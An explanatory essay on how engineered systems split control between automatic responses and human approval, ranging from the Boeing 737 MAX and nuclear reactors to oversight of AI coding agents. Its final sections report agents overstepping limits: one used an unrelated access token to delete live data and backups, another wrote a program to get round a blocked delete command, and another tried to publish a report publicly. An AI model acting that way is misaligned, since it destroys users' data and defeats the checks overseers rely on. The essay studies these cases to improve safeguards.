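Boeing's simulator tests could not have revealed the problem with competing warnings. The NTSB found that the testers made the stabiliser move but did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the other warnings.

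Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. It expected them to respond within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. But in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing mentioned the danger of such a slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but much of it rests on Boeing's documents. Boeing has also acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were incorrect, CBS News reported.

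These assumptions affected Boeing's choice to use a single sensor. Because Boeing expected pilots to recover quickly, it rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Hazards rated "major" did not require a backup sensor. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing failed to repeat its safety assessments after making MCAS more powerful. The NTSB, however, noted that pilots did reassess the hazard in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Either way, Boeing never tested the combination of warnings that the accident crews faced.

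Boeing's designers were therefore relying on a human to intervene at the last second, which Santoro warns against. But they also had the advantages he hopes design-stage control will provide, including years to think, test data and expert colleagues. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, engineers discussed both faulty readings and repeated activations, and those at a meeting concluded that no redesign was needed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor.

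Designers may also be under pressure, though not the kind soldiers face. In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests inside the company, and 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. They described heavy workloads and tight schedules.

A person did save one flight, the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat, who had the advantage of not having to fly the aircraft, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain later reported some of the warnings but not the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked. One rescue in three flights is weak evidence of how often pilots would succeed, but it shows that an unreliable override can still be worth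 keeping.

Operators could also have watched for the wrong readings as a sign of trouble. Boeing had designed an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet, Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing's revised software compares the sensors, keeps MCAS off if they differ too much, and allows only one push each time the reading becomes too high. This is a good use of design-stage control because leaving MCAS off rarely does much harm and the change protects every aircraft that has it.

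Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), so the design was not the only cause. But the other factors would have mattered much less if the design had not let a single bad sensor push the nose down repeatedly.

### Who answers for a killing?

So far, the case for or against approval has depended on which arrangement does less harm. But some people would require human approval for every killing even if this led to more mistakes. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* argues more broadly that keeping people in the loop is a moral decision about who is responsible, not a design choice to optimise.

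One reason is that someone should answer for each death. A commander who orders the bombing of a building that turns out to be a school can face consequences. If software picked the building, it is harder to say who should face them. In the Modern War Institute article, Santoro argues that everyone along the chain is accountable, but in different ways. The armed forces already distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. He would extend these distinctions to the engineers who build a system, the officials who buy it and the leaders who authorise its use. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault.

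This has the advantage of reaching the people who had the power and time to prevent the error. But when many people share the work, each may know too little to be clearly at fault. At Boeing, the chief project engineer approved the design without knowing about the single sensor, and the engineer who asked about the sensor did not have the final say. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only Boeing employee whom prosecutors had charged over the MAX. Santoro recognises this difficulty in his hypothetical city, where no single official can fully explain how the software resolved its trade-offs.

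An army could reduce this problem by naming the responsible people in advance. One senior officer would sign for the threshold, and a commander would sign for each use of the system, including its area, hours and permitted targets. Someone would then answer for every death, even without having approved each attack. This would satisfy people who want accountability if the officers had seen the test results and could have refused to sign.

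Human judgment at the design stage would not satisfy people who think a human must make the decision itself. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. According to what is usually called the dignity argument, people facing death are owed the attention of someone who understands what killing them means and could choose to spare them. A van driver gets no such attention if a system attacks the van because it fits a pattern.

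Santoro could reply that armies already decide in general terms, through doctrine and rules of engagement, whom soldiers may attack. Artillery crews also kill people they have never seen. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that this is a reason to regret such weapons, not to build more. But their position can lead to more deaths. If attacks with human approval killed ten civilians where the system alone would have killed six, four more people would have died to uphold a principle meant to protect dignity, although their own dignity mattered too.

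The dignity argument also covers fewer cases than it may seem to. It is most convincing for a planned attack on particular people, when an officer has time to consider who they are. It gives no reason to require approval before a battery intercepts an unmanned rocket, because the target isn't a person. It also doesn't support requiring approval from an operator who has half a second to press a button, because the operator can't give anyone much thought in that time.

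### When the nearest person takes the blame

Requiring approval can also put responsibility on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Chiodo and colleagues' account of Elish's point, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the machine, which can stay in use despite its faults.

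Chiodo and colleagues point to the aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe, where the employee behind the wheel was held legally liable and the company was not. She bore some of the blame, but she had not chosen Uber's staffing or its software settings. The researchers argue that courts should look more closely at how much control the person really had.

When a person can only accept or reject what a machine proposes, it is clear who took the last step, so that person may be the easiest to blame despite having little influence on the outcome. Someone who works with the machine throughout has more influence, but a court will find it harder to separate their contribution from the machine's. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off between influence and clear responsibility is unavoidable.

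Blaming the operator is also dangerous if it delays a repair. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA quickly blamed the pilots but took too long to recognise how dangerous MCAS was. The FAA told crews how to respond if the nose kept dropping, but removed the mention of MCAS from its draft directive. The MAX stayed in service with the same software, and less than five months later the Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault.

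## How do engineered systems divide control by the time available?

Boeing expected pilots to respond to an unwanted nose-down command within about four seconds. Nuclear regulators rely much less on a quick human response. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that a plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes after a fault even if nobody responds. Reactor accidents are among the gravest industrial accidents, yet this guidance leaves the first half-hour to machines. Machines also respond first, and people make later decisions, in a collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft and in stock exchanges' limits on share price swings.

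### Half an hour without the operators

Sensors in a nuclear power reactor track temperature, pressure and other conditions. When a reading crosses a set limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% of what it produced at full power, so other automatic systems keep cooling it.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The company that runs the plant has to show in its safety analysis that the plant would stay within its limits if the operators did nothing during that time. Operators may act sooner, but the company cannot count on this in its analysis. Regulators across western Europe apply a similar rule to reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room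 and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The rule is based on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. If a tank holds enough cooling water for the first half-hour, nobody has to make a hasty decision about the water supply. The figure is not a measurement of how long people need, which ONR acknowledges would differ for each fault and each plant.

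Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after a pipe breaks. The operators need 12 minutes to work out what happened and another five to start a backup pump by hand, so they would probably finish by minute 18. If the reactor needs the pump by minute 20, ONR would still expect it to start automatically, because the analysis can't assume the operators will act before minute 31. If the reactor doesn't need the pump until minute 50, a person can start it, because an operator who begins at minute 31 would finish by minute 36, with 14 minutes to spare.

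During the half-hour, operators can start a safety system early or get a failed one working. But the design should prevent them from stopping a correctly working system while the signal that triggered it lasts, so they have no veto over automatic cooling when they are most likely to misuse one. Humans control the cooling earlier, when engineers choose the limits and the size of the pumps.

ONR allows exceptions. A crane driver can count as a reliable safeguard in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already handling the load, has a clear alarm, and always responds by stopping the crane. ONR also warns that the time available is never the only influence on how well operators perform, and may not be the main one.

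### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The automatic protection worked at first. A relief valve opened within six seconds to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut down within 12, according to the chronology the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued eight days later in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

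The valve should have closed again a few seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and soon reduced the flow from the other.

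They did this because the water level was high in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. A high level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely. This time, the level was high because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, which made this harder to work out.

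The plant lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute, so the pumps at full flow could have replaced the water about three times as fast as it escaped. If the operators had left them running, the accident would probably have stayed minor. Instead, the core began to overheat after nearly two hours and partly melted. It was the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear power plant, although the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects.

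The operators also corrected a problem that the automation could not. Other emergency pumps had started in order to supply the steam generators, but closed valves blocked the flow. After eight minutes an operator noticed and opened them. ONR's rule lets operators help a safety system to work but not stop it, so it would permit opening the valves but not cutting back the injection pumps.

Preventing the operators from turning off the pumps for 30 minutes might not have saved the core by itself. They took about two hours and 20 minutes to close off the leak, so they could easily have made the mistake of turning off the pumps after half an hour. The NRC's instructions to the owners of similar reactors therefore combined a waiting time with evidence of the reactor's condition. Operators could stop the injection after 20 minutes only if the cooling water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below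 its boiling point, or if other pumps had been supplying enough water steadily for 20 minutes. They also had to check the pressure and other readings rather than rely on the pressuriser level alone.

### The last moment to pull up

A fighter pilot about to hit the ground has only seconds to react and may be unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (Lockheed Martin, *Auto GCAS*), then returns control to the pilot.

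Earlier systems only sounded a warning. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why that was not enough. Warnings were prone to false alarms, an unconscious or disoriented pilot could not respond to them, and even an alert pilot might misread one or pull up wrongly.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three aims in order: doing no harm, staying out of the pilot's way, and preventing collisions. It makes sense to rank preventing collisions last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots can switch the system off and it can't save anyone when it is off.

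The developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to work out how late an automatic recovery had to begin for pilots not to find it a nuisance. The system has to act within the "nuisance budget", which is the time between that point and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

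Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as that moment approaches, so the recovery doesn't surprise the pilot. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. They also worried about too much trust, because pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more recklessly.

The test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots insist on final authority over their aircraft, but this proved risky. In an account published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the engineer Mark Skoog said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction could take the aircraft through its altitude floor. Lockheed Martin says the F-16 system has an override, but these tests are a good reason to make any override require a deliberate action, so that a confused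 pilot can't trigger it by leaning on the stick.

#### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the figures as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes one clear case in which a trainee lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

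Other cases are harder to classify. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving F-22s, whose version of the system keeps the aircraft above a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. In 2020 the software took over from a disoriented pilot over Alaska who was partly upside down and diving at about 600 miles an hour. In 2021 it took over from a pilot who was diving towards the Pacific at about 800 miles an hour while looking for another aircraft. At that speed and angle, the pilot was less than six seconds from the water.

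In 2016 the software only sounded an alert, about ten seconds before the aircraft would have hit the water, and the pilot pulled up. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only the one over Alaska. The 2016 incident suggests a warning can be enough when the pilot is conscious and has a few seconds left.

A count of saves also leaves out any harm the system does. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, propose a fuller test for a light-aircraft version. They divide the risk of a collision when the system is fitted, including collisions it causes, by the risk without it, and require a result below one. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a reminder that it isn't enough to show that a safety system prevents accidents.

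LeClair and colleagues also propose limits on how often the system may act wrongly. In cruise over mountains, at least 1,000 feet up, it should pull up unnecessarily no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault that creates a new risk of collision should happen no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours elsewhere. Their test flights totaled only 61.3 hours. Even with no errors, that much flying would rule out only error rates above about one in 20 hours, with 95% confidence, so they think many simulated flights are also necessary.

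### Trading halts and Knight Capital

Share prices can collapse within seconds, before any trader knows why. US exchanges therefore prevent trades at prices too far from a share's recent average. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index pauses the whole US stock market for 15 minutes. Traders can use a pause to look for news, cancel orders and enter new ones. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction.

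These limits slow sudden price swings, but they don't reliably protect a firm from its own software. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because it had no effective automatic stop. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

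A technician installing new trading software at Knight had missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old program for splitting a customer's order into smaller ones. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that the program used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested it. When trading opened, 212 customer orders triggered the program, which sent out millions of orders without stopping. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

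Before trading opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff then saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor sounded an alarm.

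Staff tried to fix the software while it was still trading. They removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which set off the old fault on those servers too. They could have disconnected the system from the market at any point, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so. As at Three Mile Island, people under pressure acted on a wrong diagnosis and made the problem worse.

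If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. A limit for the whole firm would have to be higher, or it would keep stopping normal business. But even an automatic stop at $100 million would have cut Knight off after about 41 seconds. If the losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million, less than the $12 million penalty the SEC later imposed.

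### Why the first response can be automatic

In reactor protection, Auto GCAS and trading halts, a fast automatic layer takes a simple action that gains time, and people make the more complicated decisions afterwards.

| | Reactor | Fighter aircraft | Stock exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a reading crosses a safety limit | the predicted path meets the ground | a price stays at its limit |
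| Automatic response | drop the control rods and start cooling | roll level and pull up | pause trading |
| Can the people involved stop it? | not while the danger signal lasts | the pilot can override it | traders can't |
| What people decide next | what to repair and when to restart | where to fly | what to buy or sell, and at what price |

The automatic layer works without identifying what went wrong. A pull-up works whether the pilot has fainted, lost track of which way is up or become fixated on another aircraft. Control rods stop the chain reaction whether a pump has failed or a pipe has burst. This is design-stage control of the kind that Santoro recommends, but the judgment is much simpler than deciding whether a white van carries a bomb. Engineers can measure pressure, altitude and price directly and test one response under many conditions.

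An unnecessary response also does relatively little harm. Suppose that failing to shut down a reactor in an emergency does 1,000 times as much harm as shutting it down unnecessarily. Automatic shutdown is then worthwhile even if 99 in 100 shutdowns are unnecessary, because the one necessary shutdown prevents about ten times as much harm as the other 99 cause.

The harm of a needless response also helps explain why reactor protection can act early while Auto GCAS waits. An unnecessary shutdown mainly costs the owner some electricity sales, whereas an unnecessary pull-up can spoil an attack, and pilots who experience too many will turn the system off.

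A system in a safe state usually still needs attention. The core at Three Mile Island melted after the reactor had shut down, because the fuel still needed cooling. A trading halt can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and investors struggled to value funds that held halted shares.

### A design sequence

Designers in other fields can apply the same approach step by step. At a waterworks, for example, a faulty pump might start adding too much chlorine to a town's water.

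1. Compare the time budget with how long people take to respond. Sherry (2025) counts the time needed to notice the problem, to react and for the machine to respond. If the water reaches the first homes in 20 minutes and the outlet valve takes two minutes to close, the operator has 18 minutes. Suppose that most operators in drills act within ten minutes, but one in ten takes 25. Relying on them would fail one time in ten, so the valve should close automatically. A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act on it. In the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214, a low-speed warning about 11 seconds before impact was too late, according to an NTSB finding that NASA quotes.

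2. Look for a safe state, and find out how long it lasts. The waterworks can close its outlet while the town draws on a water tower that holds eight hours' supply. People then have eight hours to solve the problem, provided that an alarm tells them the clock is running.

3. Take reversible steps first. Staff can easily reopen the outlet or restart the chlorine pump if the alarm was false. Designers should also check that a preparatory step doesn't remove the last barrier to an irreversible one, as happened when an order to make Patriot launchers ready caused one to fire.

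4. Cap what each action can do, and cap the total. A chlorine pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose protects the town even if the sensors and software both fail. The total matters because small actions add up. A shop that limits each automatic refund to $50 can still lose $400,000 if its software pays 10,000 false claims of $40.

5. Keep approval for irreversible steps that can wait. Draining the contaminated water into a river might kill the fish, so a manager should approve it first. There is time for a chemist to test a sample, which gives the manager information that didn't come from the faulty system. Restarting the supply should also need approval, because the town still has water and a mistaken restart could bring the danger back.

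A designer who started from the severity of the harm might divide control the wrong way round. Poisoning a town is worse than killing fish, so the popular rule that higher stakes require tighter human control would put the strictest approval requirement on closing the outlet, where waiting could make people ill.

### When there is no safe state

The sequence is harder to apply when the safe response depends on the circumstances. Stopping a car is usually safe in a quiet street but may be deadly on a motorway. For an aircraft with a failed engine, stopping is right only early in the take-off run. In these cases an automatic layer has to choose between two responses, and a wrong choice may be worse than no automatic response.

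Missile defence is harder still, because firing needlessly may do as much harm as failing to fire at a real threat. The system therefore can't act on every doubtful signal, as reactor protection can.

Some of the steps still help. Commanders can limit automatic fire to periods of attack, a certain area and objects whose paths no aircraft could fly. If operators can destroy an interceptor in flight, firing becomes partly reversible, although they have only seconds to decide and may destroy one that was needed. If a radar-homing missile seems to be attacking a battery, the crew could switch off its radar. This might have protected the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado if the threat had been real, but the battery would have been unable to watch for other missiles.

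Governments can also make holding fire less dangerous by providing sirens and shelters. Suppose shelters cut the harm from missed and late interceptions by 80% in the missile-defence example, while the harm of a wrong shot stays the same. Expected harm under approval falls from 30.6 to 9.3, still well above the 5.0 for automatic firing. Under the veto, expected harm was slightly higher than under automatic firing but is now slightly lower, at 4.9. An approver who never made a mistake would reduce it to 3.8, compared with 19 without shelters.

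## What does human approval achieve when the system is an AI agent?

A waterworks has a fixed set of pumps and valves, so its designers can decide beforehand which actions need approval. That is harder with an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. An agent may read files, run commands or send messages, and nobody writes out the steps in advance.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to move the shop's website to a new server. The agent copies the pages, fixes some links, tests the result and deletes the old server. The owner can easily undo most of these steps, but the deletion might destroy the only copy of the customer records. Requiring approval for every step would make the owner click through dozens of trivial requests to reach the one that matters, while requiring no approval would leave the deletion unchecked. Giving the whole job a single risk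 rating doesn't help, because the job includes both steps that are easy to undo and one that may be impossible to undo.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool uses by agents built on its Claude models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, someone who approved every action would see about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one. The true share could be quite different, because Claude classified the actions and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying records.

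### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. These permission prompts put the user in the loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

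A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only 1% of commands are wrong, a perfect approver will accept 99%. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

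The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan comes before the work starts and concerns what the user wants, whereas a prompt usually interrupts the work over a technical detail. The figure shows that users don't approve everything by habit, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans, because some may have rejected plans after changing their minds.

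As people gain experience with Claude Code, they also shift from approving its actions in advance to stopping it when they object. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for newer users.

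Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but many have little to do with safety. Users gave missing information or corrections in 32% of them, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Monitoring also gets harder as turns get longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

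Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex. If complex tasks also tend to have higher stakes, this is the opposite of the popular rule that higher stakes require tighter human control, although a task's complexity doesn't determine how much harm it could do.

### A test with 1,053 dangerous commands

To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Each tester worked on code in a test environment. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

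Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a second model that decides whether a command may go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Requiring their approval as well would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with the two launch officers who make the same mistakes, a second approver adds little if they mostly miss what the first one misses.

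The testers had no data of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with a company's only database. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its customers could do without the prompts. Its check did somewhat worse in an earlier evaluation, where it missed 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

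In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the command as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The prompts also take up the user's time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the user catches 13.6% of those, the user will answer about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command caught. At ten seconds each, that takes about 20 hours. That is worthwhile if it saves a company's customer records, but a poor use of time if the worst outcome is a lost draft.

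In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. The agent now goes ahead unless the check blocks it, and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user can interrupt the agent, and is therefore on the loop. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

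### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's steps, which arrive faster than users can read them. The agent also does the work that would have kept users' skills and knowledge of the project fresh, a problem Bainbridge warned about with plant operators.

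Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may use people's approvals to train the next model, a danger Bainbridge's operators did not face. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans weaken the next review, which makes the approvals an even worse guide for training.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is good, and the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits it. The evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill is much weaker, and comes mostly from self-reports and studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The training loop is a hypothesis. A direct test of skill loss would have programmers review code without an agent's help, then repeat the exercise after a year of supervising one.

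One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. This difference makes overseeing an agent harder, but people may still be able to learn to do it. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are sensible even if the skill loss is modest. Overseers would take breaks, regularly do the underlying work without AI, and record their own view before seeing the agent's. The person who approves the work would not benefit from its approval.

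Boredom can weaken oversight too. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five finished, anonymous conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved, but did not approve its actions. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and collected four rounds of questionnaires. After about two months, they added five features to the tutors' screen and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors then worked with these changes for about three weeks.

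The tutors called the work "boring" and "like a chore", and complained mainly that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work less repetitive, and a page for sharing examples gave them "a sense of community", but neither feature showed them whether their feedback was helping.

The tutors also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show such disagreements but that someone in charge has to set the standard. They did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, and eight people are too few for statistical analysis, so the study is better evidence about what makes the work unrewarding than about what makes it effective. Still, a company that asks staff to approve an agent's actions could easily tell them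 which actions to refuse and what happened after they refused.

### How an agent deleted a live database

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, which held two and a half years of students' work. The trouble began with a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Fortune (2026) blamed that mistake for the loss, but Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes several more steps before the deletion.

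Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, managed its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes online infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of what it has already created. He was adding a second website from the new laptop but had left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform generated a plan to build everything again.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says the plan contained about a hundred items when he had expected five or six. He was suspicious, but he had switched off the permission prompts, so the agent was already building them while he was thinking. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his files from the old laptop, including the real state file. The agent unpacked them into its working folder, and he didn't notice.

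The agent then proposed a command called "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev thought the list contained only the duplicates and let the command run. It deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
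| Approval before the agent built anything | Probably, because Grigorev already doubted the plan |
| Approval before the final deletion | Probably not, because he thought the command was sensible |
| A veto over the final deletion | No, he could have stopped the command and chose not to |
| No access to the live system | Yes |
| A separate backup | No, but he could have restored the data himself, losing less than a day's work |

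Approval would have been more useful at the first step than at the last, even though the last was the irreversible one. By the last step, approval and a veto would both have depended on Grigorev's false belief about the list. A prompt showing only the command would not have corrected that belief, but one that named the live database might have, just as the hundred unexpected items had alerted him earlier.

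Claude's replies had also recommended a separate setup for the new website, but Grigorev rejected that advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reads every plan and runs Terraform commands himself. A nightly job copies the data to storage that Terraform doesn't control. He still uses one Amazon account for everything, because separate accounts seem like too much work for one person.

### Confinement, narrow permissions and undo

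Designers can limit the damage from an agent's harmful action without relying on a person to notice it. They can, for example, run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only the files and tools it needs. If the agent deletes everything there, the live system keeps running. But someone has to configure each new tool, and many jobs need a connection to the outside world, which weakens the isolation.

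Narrow permissions work better than a list of forbidden commands, because an agent can often reach the same result another way. Grigorev repeats a story he saw online about an agent that was blocked from using a delete command, so it wrote a short program to delete the files. An agent without a password for the live database can't get around the restriction so easily, unless it can find the password elsewhere.

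Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026, it was using an AI agent in Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, on a test version of its system. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live data and its backups with a single request, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, which shows how little protection an instruction gives without a technical barrier.

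PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, which gave customers time to undo them, but it immediately carried out deletions requested by software, including the agent's. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

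A delay like this makes an irreversible step reversible without anyone having to approve it. It works only if someone notices in time, which is likely when a whole business stops working and less likely when one old folder disappears. It also can't help with a leak. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. The automated check blocked this, but otherwise, deleting the page later might not have removed every copy.

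With these protections in place, people can save their attention for steps that remain irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. The classes range from reading and drafting to moving money, changing access rights and creating further agents. In the paper's example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose a change, but a person must approve adding the change to the main program. The agent has no permission to release software or read passwords.

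The main difficulty is identifying the irreversible steps. Crane's agent was meant to be working on a test system, and Grigorev thought he was removing duplicates. A rule based on what a command appears to do would have failed in both cases. It is safer to base the rule on what the command could affect if the agent or the user were wrong about the situation.

Hsu and colleagues point out another difficulty, which arises when several agents work together. One agent might look up an account, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it, so the group can move money although none could alone. Human approval therefore has to cover the combined result.

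### Would fewer prompts miss more errors?

Fewer prompts also mean fewer chances to catch an error that nobody foresaw. The list that worried Grigorev was a plan to create things, so a rule requiring approval only for irreversible steps would have let it through. Someone who sees only the riskiest steps knows less about how the agent reached them. Anthropic accepts that switching to its automated check is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

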